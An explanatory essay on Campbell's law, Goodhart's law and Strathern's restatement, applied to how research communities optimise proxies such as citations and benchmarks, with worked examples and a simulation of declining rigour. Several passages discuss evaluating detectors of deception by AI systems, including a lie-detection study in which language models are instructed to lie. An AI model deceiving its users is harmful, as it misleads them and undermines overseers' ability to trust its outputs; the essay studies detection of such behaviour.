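# Campbell's law, Goodhart's law and Strathern's restatement applied to research aims

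## Research aims, proxies and four ways a proxy can fail

Campbell's law, Goodhart's law and Strathern's restatement date from the 1970s and 1990s and are worded differently, but all three hold, roughly, that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people use it to make decisions. The social scientist Donald Campbell was concerned with school testing, the economist Charles Goodhart with monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the auditing of universities.

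Much of the recent technical writing on the subject concerns AI systems trained to maximise a score. Research communities also work towards scores to pursue their own aims. Scientists who want to find out important things count citations. AI researchers who want better systems compare results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A research community here includes researchers and the journals, funders, universities and laboratories whose decisions shape what researchers work on.

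### Why a community works through proxies

A research community's *aim*, G, is what it is trying to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy*, M, is a measurable quantity that the community uses in place of G because it usually can't measure G directly.

Sometimes the aim is too vague to measure directly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the example of "being a good scientist". This is extremely hard to formalise, so people use the impact of a scientist's work as a proxy, and since impact is also hard to measure, they use the number of citations as a proxy for impact. Either proxy can fail without the other failing.

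In other cases the aim is clear enough but the evidence comes too late. A journal editor would like to know whether other laboratories will be able to replicate a study (get the same result when they repeat it). Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that this information does not exist yet when the editor has to accept or reject the paper. A hiring committee that relies on publication records cannot recover it either.

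Some aims also concern things that are very hard to observe, such as deception by AI systems. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a deception detector requires examples confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give the need to choose as a further reason for using proxies, one that would apply even if everyone could see the aim. A funder with forty applications and money for five has to rank them. A consistent ranking (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) amounts to placing every application on a single scale, however much information goes into it.

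So a proxy is not a mistake in itself. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* criticises maximising proxies but grants that they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. Neth's example of the harm is a university department that maximises its publication count. At first the department's research improves. But time is limited, and its members start to neglect what the count leaves out, such as significance and originality. Eventually they flood journals with variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

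### Learning from a measure and deciding by it

The department could have kept a record of its publications for years without any of this happening. The trouble came from using the record to make decisions. In a footnote to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a measure as a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, and say that it becomes a metric when someone uses it for decisions.

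A proxy is a *target* when rewards, funding, publication or choices of method depend on it. A proxy can become a target even if nobody offers a prize. For example, a researcher who starts a project from the top method in a published ranking has, in a small way, made the ranking a target.

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly choices favour whatever scores high on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant model it with a threshold, c. Only options that score at least c survive, so a higher c means more pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe it by the fraction of options that survives, so a conference that accepts one paper in a hundred applies more pressure than one that accepts half. John and colleagues note that many writers also tie the pressure to the stakes, meaning how much the people being measured stand to gain or lose.

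### An invented example

In this invented example, researchers in a field want deceptive behaviour by AI systems in everyday use to be caught. They cannot observe their success directly, so they have built a test set of 1,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems, half labelled "deceptive" and half "honest". Anyone can download the transcripts and labels. A detection method judges each transcript deceptive or honest, and its score is its accuracy, the percentage of its verdicts that match the labels. Typical methods score 80%.

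*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a study of lie detection that uses Liars' Bench, a dataset of language model replies, each labelled "honest" or "lie". The study trains its detectors on replies to a user who asks whether a statement is true or false, while separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. These instructions make the lies comparatively easy to label, but a detector that works on instructed lies may not work on a system that deceives without being told to. The study therefore also tests the detectors on other kinds of lie, to find out whether they detect lying in general or only the kind they were trained on.

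The *discrepancy* is the difference between proxy and aim for a given method, paper or researcher:

M = G + discrepancy

The term and the formula come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same sum for their simplest case, with random noise as the second term. The sum only makes sense if M and G are on the same scale, which limits its use, since scientific worth is not measured in citations. The invented field does allow a common scale. Let G be the percentage of verdicts that a method would get right on an equal mix of deceptive and honest conversations from actual deployment. Measuring G would require somebody to know the truth about each conversation.

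Suppose one method scores 84% on the test set but would score 76% in deployment, a discrepancy of 8 points. Some of that may be due to chance in the selection of these 1,000 transcripts, some to wrong labels, and some to differences between the transcripts and what deployed systems do. Researchers in the field can't observe the deployment score, so they can't calculate the discrepancy.

If every method scored 8 points lower in deployment than on the test set, the field would be overconfident but would still choose the best method. It can choose a worse method when the discrepancy differs between methods. Suppose one method scores 84% on the test set and 76% in deployment, while another scores 82% and 79%. The field would choose the first because it scores two points higher on the test set, even though it scores three points lower in deployment.

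How well the proxy tracks the aim over the whole range of methods depends on how much the discrepancy varies. If the discrepancy is independent of the aim, then in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model the correlation between M and G is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

where ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of G. With a discrepancy that spreads half as widely as the aim (ε = 0.5), the correlation comes to about 0.89. For learning about methods in general, that is a good measure.

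But the 0.89 correlation is across all the methods. Among those with the top 1% of scores, the correlation can be much lower, zero or even negative, depending on how the discrepancies are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the measure is no longer a good one when the correlation in the selected group is zero or negative. That correlation only compares the selected methods with one another. They may still be better, on average, than the rejected methods, so a low correlation among them does not by itself show that the selection did any harm.

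### The four variants

In a December 2017 post, Scott Garrabrant proposed that there are at least four mechanisms by which a proxy fails when people optimize for it. He and David Manheim developed them further in a 2018 paper. They call such a failure a Goodhart effect, but add that their categories do not match what the laws' originators discussed. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, illustrates all four with height and basketball.

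- *Regressional*: selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the winners are worse than they look. Height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time stood only 6'3", and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches scores at which the relation between proxy and aim seen earlier no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk.
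- *Causal*: proxy and aim are correlated, but acting to raise the proxy does not raise the aim. A person who wants to be taller, notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball has made this mistake.
- *Adversarial*: someone with a goal of their own exploits the fact that the proxy is a target. Aspiring professionals who know that teams look for height might lie about theirs.

The variants occur under different conditions. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the regressional and extremal variants require only selection, meaning that someone picks from existing options. In the invented field, a reviewer who compares finished methods by their scores is selecting. The causal variant requires an intervention, as when a researcher alters a method until its score goes up. The adversarial variant requires a second party whose goal differs from that of whoever relies on the proxy, and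 this party may use any of the other mechanisms. Real cases often mix several variants, which makes the variants harder to tell apart.

### Whose goal?

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between the proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends" collapses under optimization. Their basic model has a single actor, the *regulator*, whose true goal assigns a value to every possible state of the world. The regulator knows too little to act on the goal, so it acts on the proxy instead. A company that trains one AI system and a ministry that pays schools by their test results both fit this description fairly well. Manheim and Garrabrant say their categories also cover many human systems that rely on metrics, but they do not discuss cases where the optimizer is a crowd.

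Nobody in the invented field is in the regulator's position. The people who compiled the test set, the reviewers who ask for higher scores, the funder who quotes those scores and the doctoral student looking for a method to extend all apply some pressure, but none of them decided the total. Many of them also submit their own methods, so they are setting the standard while trying to meet it. They may also want slightly different things. One member might count any knowingly false statement as deceptive, while another might count only a sustained plan to mislead.

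The goal can also change. John and colleagues describe academia as a distributed social system in which the goal "may be a dynamically changing social agreement". If so, M − G can change even when the test set and every method stay the same, because the system's members have come to want something else. If they come to want a high score, the discrepancy disappears because the goal has been redefined. None of the four variants describes this process, because all of them hold G fixed.

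Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, objects more radically that most proxies are impossible translations, because the goal is abstract and has many meanings while the measure supposedly has one. He concludes that it is wrong to classify the proxy as a success or a failure at all. On that view there is often no single G to subtract. Braganza argues, by contrast, that we have to posit some goal, however difficult it is to define, because without one we cannot even formulate Goodhart's law, and its dangers then go unnoticed.

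A community can define its aim partly by pointing to cases where the proxy and the aim diverge, which makes Braganza's position less arbitrary than it may sound. Scientists who cannot agree on what progress is may well agree that a published finding nobody can replicate is not what they wanted. Similarly, members of the invented field might argue for years over the meaning of "deceptive" and still agree that a method with 90% on the test set has failed if it misses most of the plain lies told by deployed systems. Their agreement would be enough to establish that a discrepancy exists, but not to calculate it.

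Some writers have already applied the four-way classification to research. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms in describing a gap between a hidden objective and a measurable proxy in peer review. It is less clear which of the four mechanisms operate when the optimizer is a community pursuing its own aim. It is not obvious who the adversary would be when the people being measured also hold the aim, or who is intervening when nobody is in charge.

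## What Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern each claimed

People now apply the name "Goodhart's law" to almost any measure that fails. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that writers have interpreted the law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous. They add that Campbell's law and the Lucas critique, a related argument in economics, also began as specific claims. The original claims by Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern concern different failures. Campbell described people who falsified a statistic or distorted their work to suit it, Goodhart a statistical relationship that broke down, and Strathern an exam result that no longer distinguished between students once everyone expected it.

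### Campbell's two laws

Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, asks how anyone can find out whether a government programme has worked. Most of the paper deals with experiments, comparison groups and administrators who resist evaluation. Near the end he turns to statistics that governments already used in their decisions, such as the unemployment rate, and suggests thinking of them as akin to votes in an election. He then states two "pessimistic laws", which he offers "at least for the U.S. scene". The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions,

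- the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and
- the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

So a number can become false, or the activity it measures can get worse, and either can happen without the other. A school that alters its pupils' answers has false scores, but its lessons may be as good as before. A school that drops history to make time for a mathematics test may report its scores honestly and still give a worse education.

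Campbell supports the laws with examples that he takes seriously but calls "predominantly anecdotal". His first is from Chicago, where vote counting had elaborate precautions against fraud. The census had few, and a dishonest official could easily have got round them. Yet people there distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, and he thinks they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, so somebody always had a reason to tamper with them. Until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions, and for decades politicians had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each one. The census did miss many young Black men, but that is a different problem from tampering.

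The police example shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Campbell takes the details from Jerome Skolnick's 1966 book *Justice Without Trial*. Officers failed to record some complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime, and this was hard to check because nobody kept an independent record of complaints. Officers also bargained with burglars caught in the act, who could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The more burglaries they confessed to, the lighter the sentence became. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

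In an invented example, a city receives 100 burglary complaints and solves 20, so its clearance rate is 20%. If officers leave 20 of the unsolved complaints out of the records, the rate rises to 20 out of 80, or 25%. If a burglar already in custody then confesses to ten of the unsolved burglaries still on record in exchange for leniency, the rate rises to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, though the police haven't caught anyone new. Leaving out complaints corrupts the indicator, and the bargain also corrupts the process, because the burglar who admits to the most crimes gets the shortest sentence.

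Employment offices were a milder case, in which the performance figures could all have been true. When managers judged staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick interviews that did little good. When managers counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

Campbell also gives the example of Soviet factories, which he takes from 1950s books on Soviet industry. The value of a factory's output, its total weight and the number of items had all been useful measures of production before they became official goals. When the goal was value, a factory would make a single product to avoid stopping to change its tools. A nail factory made the largest nails if its target was weight, and the smallest if its target was number. Factories could meet these targets without lying, but customers couldn't get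 the sizes of nail they needed.

The example closest to a research benchmark comes from Texarkana, where contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose, and they were caught teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. In the notation of the previous section, they were claiming that M and G were the same, so there could be no discrepancy. Most people thought this was a scandal, but Campbell reports that people were still arguing over a less blatant practice, coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests.

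Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that when scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching. Strathern made a similar claim two decades later, although Campbell was writing about one kind of measure and gave a condition under which it works.

The last case is the body count in Vietnam. Early estimates of enemy casualties had been unverifiable and unbelievably large, so the US military introduced a more conservative figure, the number of enemy dead left on the battlefield. Commanders then used it to judge individual battalions, and having bodies to count became a military goal, either alongside older goals such as gaining territory or instead of them. This is closer to a change of aim than to cheating. Campbell even attributes Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre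 to the need for bodies in the weekly report, but he cites no source, and the claim attributes a lot to one statistic. The example is useful without that claim, because the body count was probably a better measure than the estimates it replaced, and the trouble came from how commanders used it.

All of Campbell's examples are cases in which something went wrong. He does not count how many of the indicators governments relied on remained uncorrupted. His examples make it plausible that using an indicator corrupts it, in several quite different settings, but they can't show how often this happens or how much use it takes.

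### His exceptions and his remedies

Campbell names two indicators that seemed "relatively immune to distortion", the census and the cost-of-living index. The census fits his laws because, by his account, politicians had hardly used it. The cost-of-living index is harder to explain, because he also lists it among the indicators that had already become recognised tools for decisions. If it was both influential and sound, then influence alone is not enough to ruin an indicator, and something in the way officials produced the index may have protected it. Campbell does not say what, but he wants people to study how such indicators are organised.

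Campbell also noticed that an outside evaluator uncovered the corruption in Texarkana, and that the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog in a later American project of the same kind. He proposed giving such outsiders a permanent role.

Elsewhere in the paper, Campbell says evaluators should study policies and refuse to evaluate individual people. He thinks this is morally right, but admits that he also recommends it out of "cowardice", because administrators and clients can sabotage an evaluation and will try to if their careers or interests are at stake. Ranking individual scientists by their citations goes against this advice. He also wants evaluators to collect the opinions of staff, clients and local observers. If these opinions contradict the numbers, evaluators should distrust the numbers until they understand why.

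Campbell hopes that several indicators, all imperfect, will do less harm than one, but he notes that V. F. Ridgway doubted this in a pessimistic 1956 paper on the harmful effects of performance measures.

The nail factory example suggests one reason for doubt. A ministry that looked at weight, number and value together would stop factories from making only giant nails. But if one factory leads on weight and another on number, the ministry has to decide how many nails are worth a tonne before it can say which did better. As John and colleagues point out about rankings in general, a consistent ranking amounts to a single scale, and a manager who knows the scale can look for the easiest way to score well on it. Using several indicators may still reduce the problem, because the manager has to distort more of them at once, but it doesn't remove it.

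### Goodhart's broken relationship

Goodhart's case comes from monetary policy, and nobody in it had to falsify anything. He later told the story in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry about his own law. The second edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* carries an entry of his under the same title, Goodhart (2025). The events went roughly like this:

1. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation. They could not set it directly, so they looked for something in between that they might be able to manage, and more and more of them settled on the quantity of money.
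2. There are several ways to add up the money in a country. One total might include only cash and current accounts, while another also takes in savings deposits. Economists call such a total a *monetary aggregate*. They could compare each aggregate's past movements with those of *nominal income*, the country's total income at current prices, which is closely tied to inflation.
3. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal income so far, and made it the target.
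4. By 1975 the relationship had in many cases broken down.

In an invented example of a breakdown, a country's nominal income has for years been four times its chosen monetary aggregate. Income is now £100 billion and the aggregate is £25 billion. The central bank wants income to grow by 5%, so it lets the aggregate grow by 5%, to £26.25 billion, and expects an income of £105 billion. Meanwhile, people move some of their money into accounts that the aggregate leaves out. Income reaches £112 billion, although the aggregate is on target. The ratio of income to money, called *velocity*, has risen from 4 to about 4.27.

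The figure of £26.25 billion still correctly measures how much money of that kind there is, but the bank can no longer infer income from it. Campbell's police departments had a more basic problem, because their figures no longer gave the number of complaints.

The early 1970s brought an oil shock, a jump in inflation, a property boom and bust, and sharp swings in interest rates, so Goodhart says some decline was to be expected anyway. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. That comparison is the best evidence he offers, because the shocks hit the other aggregates too. It isn't conclusive, partly because an aggregate picked for the steadiest record had probably also been lucky. He quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left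 us."

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The wording covers any regularity and does not specify how much pressure is needed or how long the collapse takes. In *Goodhart's law*, he calls it "a humorous, throwaway line" based on "limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. He had never expected people to use it regularly, let alone seriously.

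### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas published the deeper analysis that Goodhart says he lacked. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains both ideas in a dialogue. Many relationships in economic data depend on how people behave, which depends partly on the policies in force. If a government changes the policy, people may behave differently, and then the relationship changes too. So economists cannot use a relationship found in data from one policy to predict the results of another.

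In Steele's illustration, sales of wedding rings in April correlate with weddings in June and, to some extent, with births a year or so later, because people buy rings when they are going to marry. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. This happens without anyone cheating, and most of the couples may not know that the policy was about births.

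Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, and suspects that Goodhart may have overstated it for effect. Lucas held that economists could still make forecasts if they built people's likely reactions into their analysis. A central bank, for example, would consider what savers and lenders will do once it announces its target, instead of assuming that they will go on as before. Its forecasts might still be wrong for other reasons.

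Sumner, in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, calls Goodhart's law "sort of a humorous riff on the Lucas Critique". Goodhart says his law contains the core of the critique, which is that people under a new control have an incentive to adjust to it. But he thinks his law is more general because it also covers the authorities. An authority that has set a target often wants to show that it has met it, so it may change its own behaviour or knowingly ignore manipulation by the people it regulates.

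That addition is useful for thinking about research. Suppose a university notices that its most cited researchers have usually gone on to do its best work, and starts appointing people by citation count. The critique covers how applicants will respond. Goodhart's version also covers the university, which will want to say its new policy has worked and has little reason to examine closely where the citations came from.

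### Strathern and the loss of discrimination

*'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is an anthropologist's essay on British universities, which by then faced national scrutiny of their teaching, research and administration. Strathern discusses the spread of procedures for evaluating performance as a cultural practice. She grants that accountability is an important value, but argues that audit goes beyond checking, gathers a momentum of its own and "jeopardizes the life it audits". Higher education, in her view, was itself closely involved in the origins of these practices.

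The famous sentence comes from this essay: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People usually quote it alone. In the essay an example follows immediately. The more people expect a student to get an upper second, the less an upper second distinguishes one student's performance from another's. (British universities award degrees in classes, and an upper second, or 2:1, is the second highest.)

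If five students score 52, 58, 63, 67 and 74 in an exam, and 60 is enough for an upper second or better, three reach the standard and two do not. An employer who sees only whether each student reached it can distinguish between the students in 6 of the 10 possible pairs. The next year's students work harder because everyone now expects an upper second, and their marks are ten higher, at 62, 68, 73, 77 and 84. All five reach the standard, so the employer cannot use it to distinguish between any of them.

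For a large group there is a simple formula. If a proportion p of the students reach the standard, and the employer picks two students at random, the chance that the standard separates them is

2p(1 − p)

With half the students reaching it, this comes to 50%. With 90% it is 18%, and with 98% it is about 4%.

The chance of telling two students apart falls by the same amount whether more students succeed because teachers taught better, students crammed, or examiners became more generous. So a measure can lose its ability to distinguish between students while remaining accurate about each of them. In the example with five students, the measure is accurate and everyone has learned more, so by that standard the target worked.

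The formula also limits Strathern's claim, because its value is highest when p is one half. If only 20% of students used to get an upper second, the standard separated 32% of pairs, and a rise to 50% would separate more of them. Expecting students to meet the standard makes it worse at telling them apart only once most of them do. Even then, the loss comes from the cut-off rather than the exam, because the second group's marks still rank all five students. An employer who could see those marks would have lost nothing.

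### A case from research audit

Strathern's essay appeared midway through a long period in which Britain set targets for research. The government introduced its Research Assessment Exercise in 1986. Panels of academics read publications and graded each department, eventually on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5* ("five star") above that. Wright (2008) reports in *Measurements and Distortions* that the funding councils used the results to distribute 14% of their research budget in 1986, 30% in 1989 and all of it from 1992.

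The grades rose too. In 1996, 31% of the researchers in the exercise worked in departments graded 5 or 5*. By 2001, 55% did, and 80% worked in departments with one of the top three grades. When 290 overseas experts checked the 5 and 5* judgements, they rejected only nine, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the grades had become a worse measure, as a quick reading of Strathern's sentence might suggest. Wright takes the results to show that research had improved enormously.

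The experts' check is good evidence that the top grades were not a sham, but universities chose which staff to enter. In 1996 the typical department entered only 40 to 59% of them, so a department could in principle raise its grade by leaving people out. A panel that read the submitted work also couldn't see what staff had neglected in order to produce it. The funding council for England, a body that ran the exercise, conceded that any assessment as important as this one "will distort the very thing it intends to measure", as Campbell's law predicts.

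Whether the grades lost their power to discriminate depends on what people wanted them to separate. By the formula above, the line between the top grades and the rest worked slightly better in 2001, when it separated just under 50% of random pairs of researchers, than in 1996, when it separated 43%. But the funding councils used the grades to divide a budget, and too many departments had now earned a large share. According to Wright, paying every department at the existing rates would have cost another £206 million, and the government provided £30 million. The councils kept the rate for grades 5 and 5*, cut it for grade 4 and paid nothing below that. A department could therefore keep its grade, or even rise to a 4, and find that the grade brought in less money than it used to.

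### Hoskin's part in the wording

Strathern did not claim the idea behind her sentence as her own. Directly after the example of the upper second, she says that Keith Hoskin calls this "Goodhart's law". Hoskin's chapter *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) opens with his version: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Goodhart's statement was about regularities and control, and used neither "measure" nor "target". Hoskin used both words a year before Strathern's essay, and she made the sentence more memorable.

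Hoskin claims that the measure becomes bad, while Strathern claims only that it stops being good. Her weaker claim suits her example better, since an upper second that nearly everyone gets is uninformative without being false or harmful. Hoskin also explains the law differently from Goodhart. He regards it as the inevitable result of accountability, which he distinguishes from responsibility. Responsibility means answering for your own duties, such as the care of things an owner has entrusted to you, while accountability is a modern invention that requires more.

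In Strathern's account of Hoskin, people historically came to link improvement with a measurable increase, and so confused how well someone *does* perform with how well they *ought* to. For example, the upper second degree class began as a description of some students' work and became what all students should achieve.

Strathern's sentence is now quoted as Goodhart's law. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers interested in open science, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and illustrates it with Strathern's words. Goodhart had said nothing about the effect of measurement alone. Economists had measured the monetary aggregates for years, and he said the trouble began when central banks tried to use them to guide policy. Goodhart has not objected to the change in meaning. In his own entry he says that Strathern "restated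 the same concept", though a relationship that breaks down and a grade that everyone achieves seem quite different.

### Who came first

Campbell probably stated his law before Goodhart did. A footnote to the 1976 paper records that Campbell presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, fourteen months before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. The footnote does not say whether that version already contained the two laws. Jeff Rodamar investigated the question in *There ought to be a law! Campbell versus Goodhart* (2018). The web note *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions* draws on his article. It dates Campbell's formulations to talks in May and October 1974, with forerunners from about 1969, and reports that Rodamar decided in Campbell's favour. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*,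 also puts Campbell first and says that the two men noticed the problem independently. In earlier work with Garrabrant, he wrote more cautiously that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence.

The web note's explanation for the coincidence, which is also in its title, is that by the 1970s governments had used numbers to guide policy for decades, long enough for the failures to show. This is plausible, and Campbell's own examples from Vietnam and the Soviet Union fit it. But the note also acknowledges that one can tell such a story afterwards about any simultaneous discovery, and that Campbell and Goodhart may have shared an intellectual climate.

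Neither Campbell nor Goodhart was the first to see that targets distort work. Ridgway had written about it in 1956, and the studies of Soviet factories that Campbell used date from 1954 and 1957. Jerome Ravetz's *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971) had discussed how people game a system when its goals are complex or subtle. Campbell added a general law that the more a measure is used, the more damage it does. He did not claim that a forecasting relationship collapses when it is used for control. Lucas is Goodhart's rival for credit for that idea.

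### The three claims side by side

Some researchers think the similarities between these cases matter more than the differences. In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), researchers who had compared proxy failures in many fields concluded that one fundamental principle explains them: using a proxy creates pressure that makes it diverge from what it is meant to measure. They may be right about the cause, but a field that wants to fix its measure still has to know how that measure failed.

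Consider the invented field from the previous section, whose members compare methods for detecting deception on 1,000 labelled transcripts. The field would have Campbell's problem if some entrants had trained their methods on the test transcripts. A score of 95% would then not show how well a method detects deception in new transcripts, and an outsider could expose this by testing it on fresh ones. The field would have Goodhart's problem if the scores were honest but high scores no longer predicted good results in deployment once researchers chose methods by score. Fresh transcripts of the same kind would not reveal this, so the field would have to check again how well scores predict results in deployment. The field would have Strathern's problem if every method scored 98 or 99% and also worked well in deployment, because the scores would barely distinguish the methods. A harder test set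 would solve this.

| | What fails | Why | Who acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | The truth of the indicator, and the process it monitors | Jobs, money or power depend on the number | Mostly the people whose work it measures, such as police officers, contractors, factory managers and soldiers | Mostly anecdotes and other people's case studies, from several countries and kinds of work, with two apparent exceptions |
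| Goodhart | A past relationship between the target and the final goal | People change their behaviour when the policy changes | Everyone the policy affects, and the authorities that want to report success | A limited observation from the early 1970s: the chosen aggregates seemed to break down the most |
| Strathern | The power of a measure to tell people apart | Most people come to reach the level that everyone expects | Students, teachers and universities trying to improve | One example, the upper second, in an essay on the culture of audit |

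## How a research community optimizes a proxy without a central optimizer

If enough journals, funders, hiring committees and researchers favour the same proxy, it rises much as if a single optimizer were raising it, even though nobody decides how hard the community optimizes it. This happens through at least four routes, which differ in what people select, who selects it and how long each round of selection takes.

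### Four routes

The most visible route is selection. Editors and reviewers choose papers, usually within months. Funding panels choose projects, often once or twice a year, and hiring committees choose people who may then stay for decades. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that the junior evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2013 had published 22 papers on average, against 12.5 for those hired in 2005. We would expect this increase if committees counted papers, but it doesn't prove that they did, because papers also had more co-authors by 2013.

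Researchers can also see what committees reward and change their work accordingly. Each researcher selects among their own possible projects and can change course partway through one. A psychologist who can afford 200 participants could run one study with all of them or five studies with 40 each. If jobs depend on the number of papers, the five small studies look better, although each is more likely to miss a real effect.

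Research habits, such as a usual sample size, also spread through training and imitation. Doctoral students learn methods from their supervisors, and research groups copy groups that do well. If laboratories with a particular habit publish more and place more students in jobs, the habit becomes common, even if no laboratory adopted it to increase its publication count. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew longer over generations without any giraffe stretching it. Training a student takes years, but copying a rival's method can be much quicker.

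Finally, many people may search for the method that does best on one score. In the invented field, suppose that 40 laboratories each try 25 versions of a deception detector on the same 1,000 transcripts and report only their best. The field has then tried 1,000 versions and reported 40, even though each laboratory tuned its detector only modestly. Each round takes only as long as the test, perhaps an afternoon, so this route can be far faster than the others. The equivalent in experimental science is trying several analyses on the same data. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, cites a 2011 finding by Simmons and colleagues that undisclosed choices of this kind can raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 60%.

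### A model in which nobody cheats

Smaldino and McElreath wanted to know whether selection and imitation could ruin a field's methods without any help from deliberate strategy. They simulated 100 laboratories whose members never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its work is. All start at 75. A time step goes like this:

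1. Each laboratory starts an investigation with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Rigorous work is slower, so at an effort of 75 the probability is 62.5%, and at an effort of 1 it is 100%.
2. The laboratory picks a hypothesis. One new hypothesis in ten is true.
3. It tests the hypothesis. A true one gives a positive result with probability W, which the authors call power and set at 0.8. A false one gives a positive result with probability α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e), which is 5% at an effort of 75.
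4. It publishes the result if it is positive and new, and earns one point. Nobody publishes negative results on new hypotheses.
5. One laboratory closes and another opens. The program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest, then draws ten again and copies the one with the most points. The copy inherits its parent's effort, with a 1% chance of a small random change.

Smaldino and McElreath ran this for a million steps and averaged the results of 50 runs. Effort fell and false positives rose. The formulas show why. For a laboratory that works on new hypotheses for 100 steps, they give these averages:

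| Effort | Investigations | Papers | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 68 | 8 | 60 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the most careful one, so the program usually copies laboratories like it. Working faster accounts for only a small part of the difference, and most of the extra papers are false positives.

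The number of true findings also rises, from 5 to 8. If the community's aim were to publish as many true findings as possible, the careless laboratories would serve it better. But they fail if the aim is a literature that readers can believe. So even in a simulation where the truth is known, whether the proxy has failed depends on how one states G.

In another set of runs, effort stayed constant while power could change. Power and the false-positive rate both climbed to 100%, so every laboratory declared every hypothesis true. The paper calls this case unrealistic, since no real group would get away with it.

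The simulation is a poor guide to how quickly methods worsen. A laboratory lasts about 100 steps on average, so a million steps cover about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, far longer than academic science has existed. Smaldino and McElreath meant the runs as illustrations, and they point out that methods would change faster if laboratories copied successful rivals. But if methods have worsened within a few decades, inheritance this slow can't be the main reason.

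Their data from real research show that statistical power stayed low rather than declining. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect, and low power is a sign of low effort in the model's sense. In 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011, it averaged 24% for small effects. It did not improve over the period, although methodologists had been urging researchers to raise it since 1962. This is consistent with the idea that careers reward small studies, but also with many researchers misunderstanding the statistics. Smaldino and McElreath think the truth is probably a mixture.

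### What replication does in the model

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat published studies, under scoring rules that should have deterred careless work. Laboratories could publish every replication and earned half a point for each. The laboratory that had first published the result gained a tenth of a point if it held up and lost 100 points if it failed.

Fixing the share of replications, at up to half of all studies, slowed the fall in effort, but effort still ended near the bottom. A simpler version of the model helps explain why. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average than careless ones, but the highest scores went to careless laboratories whose false results, by luck, were never exposed. Since the program copies the highest-scoring of ten laboratories, these lucky ones had the most descendants.

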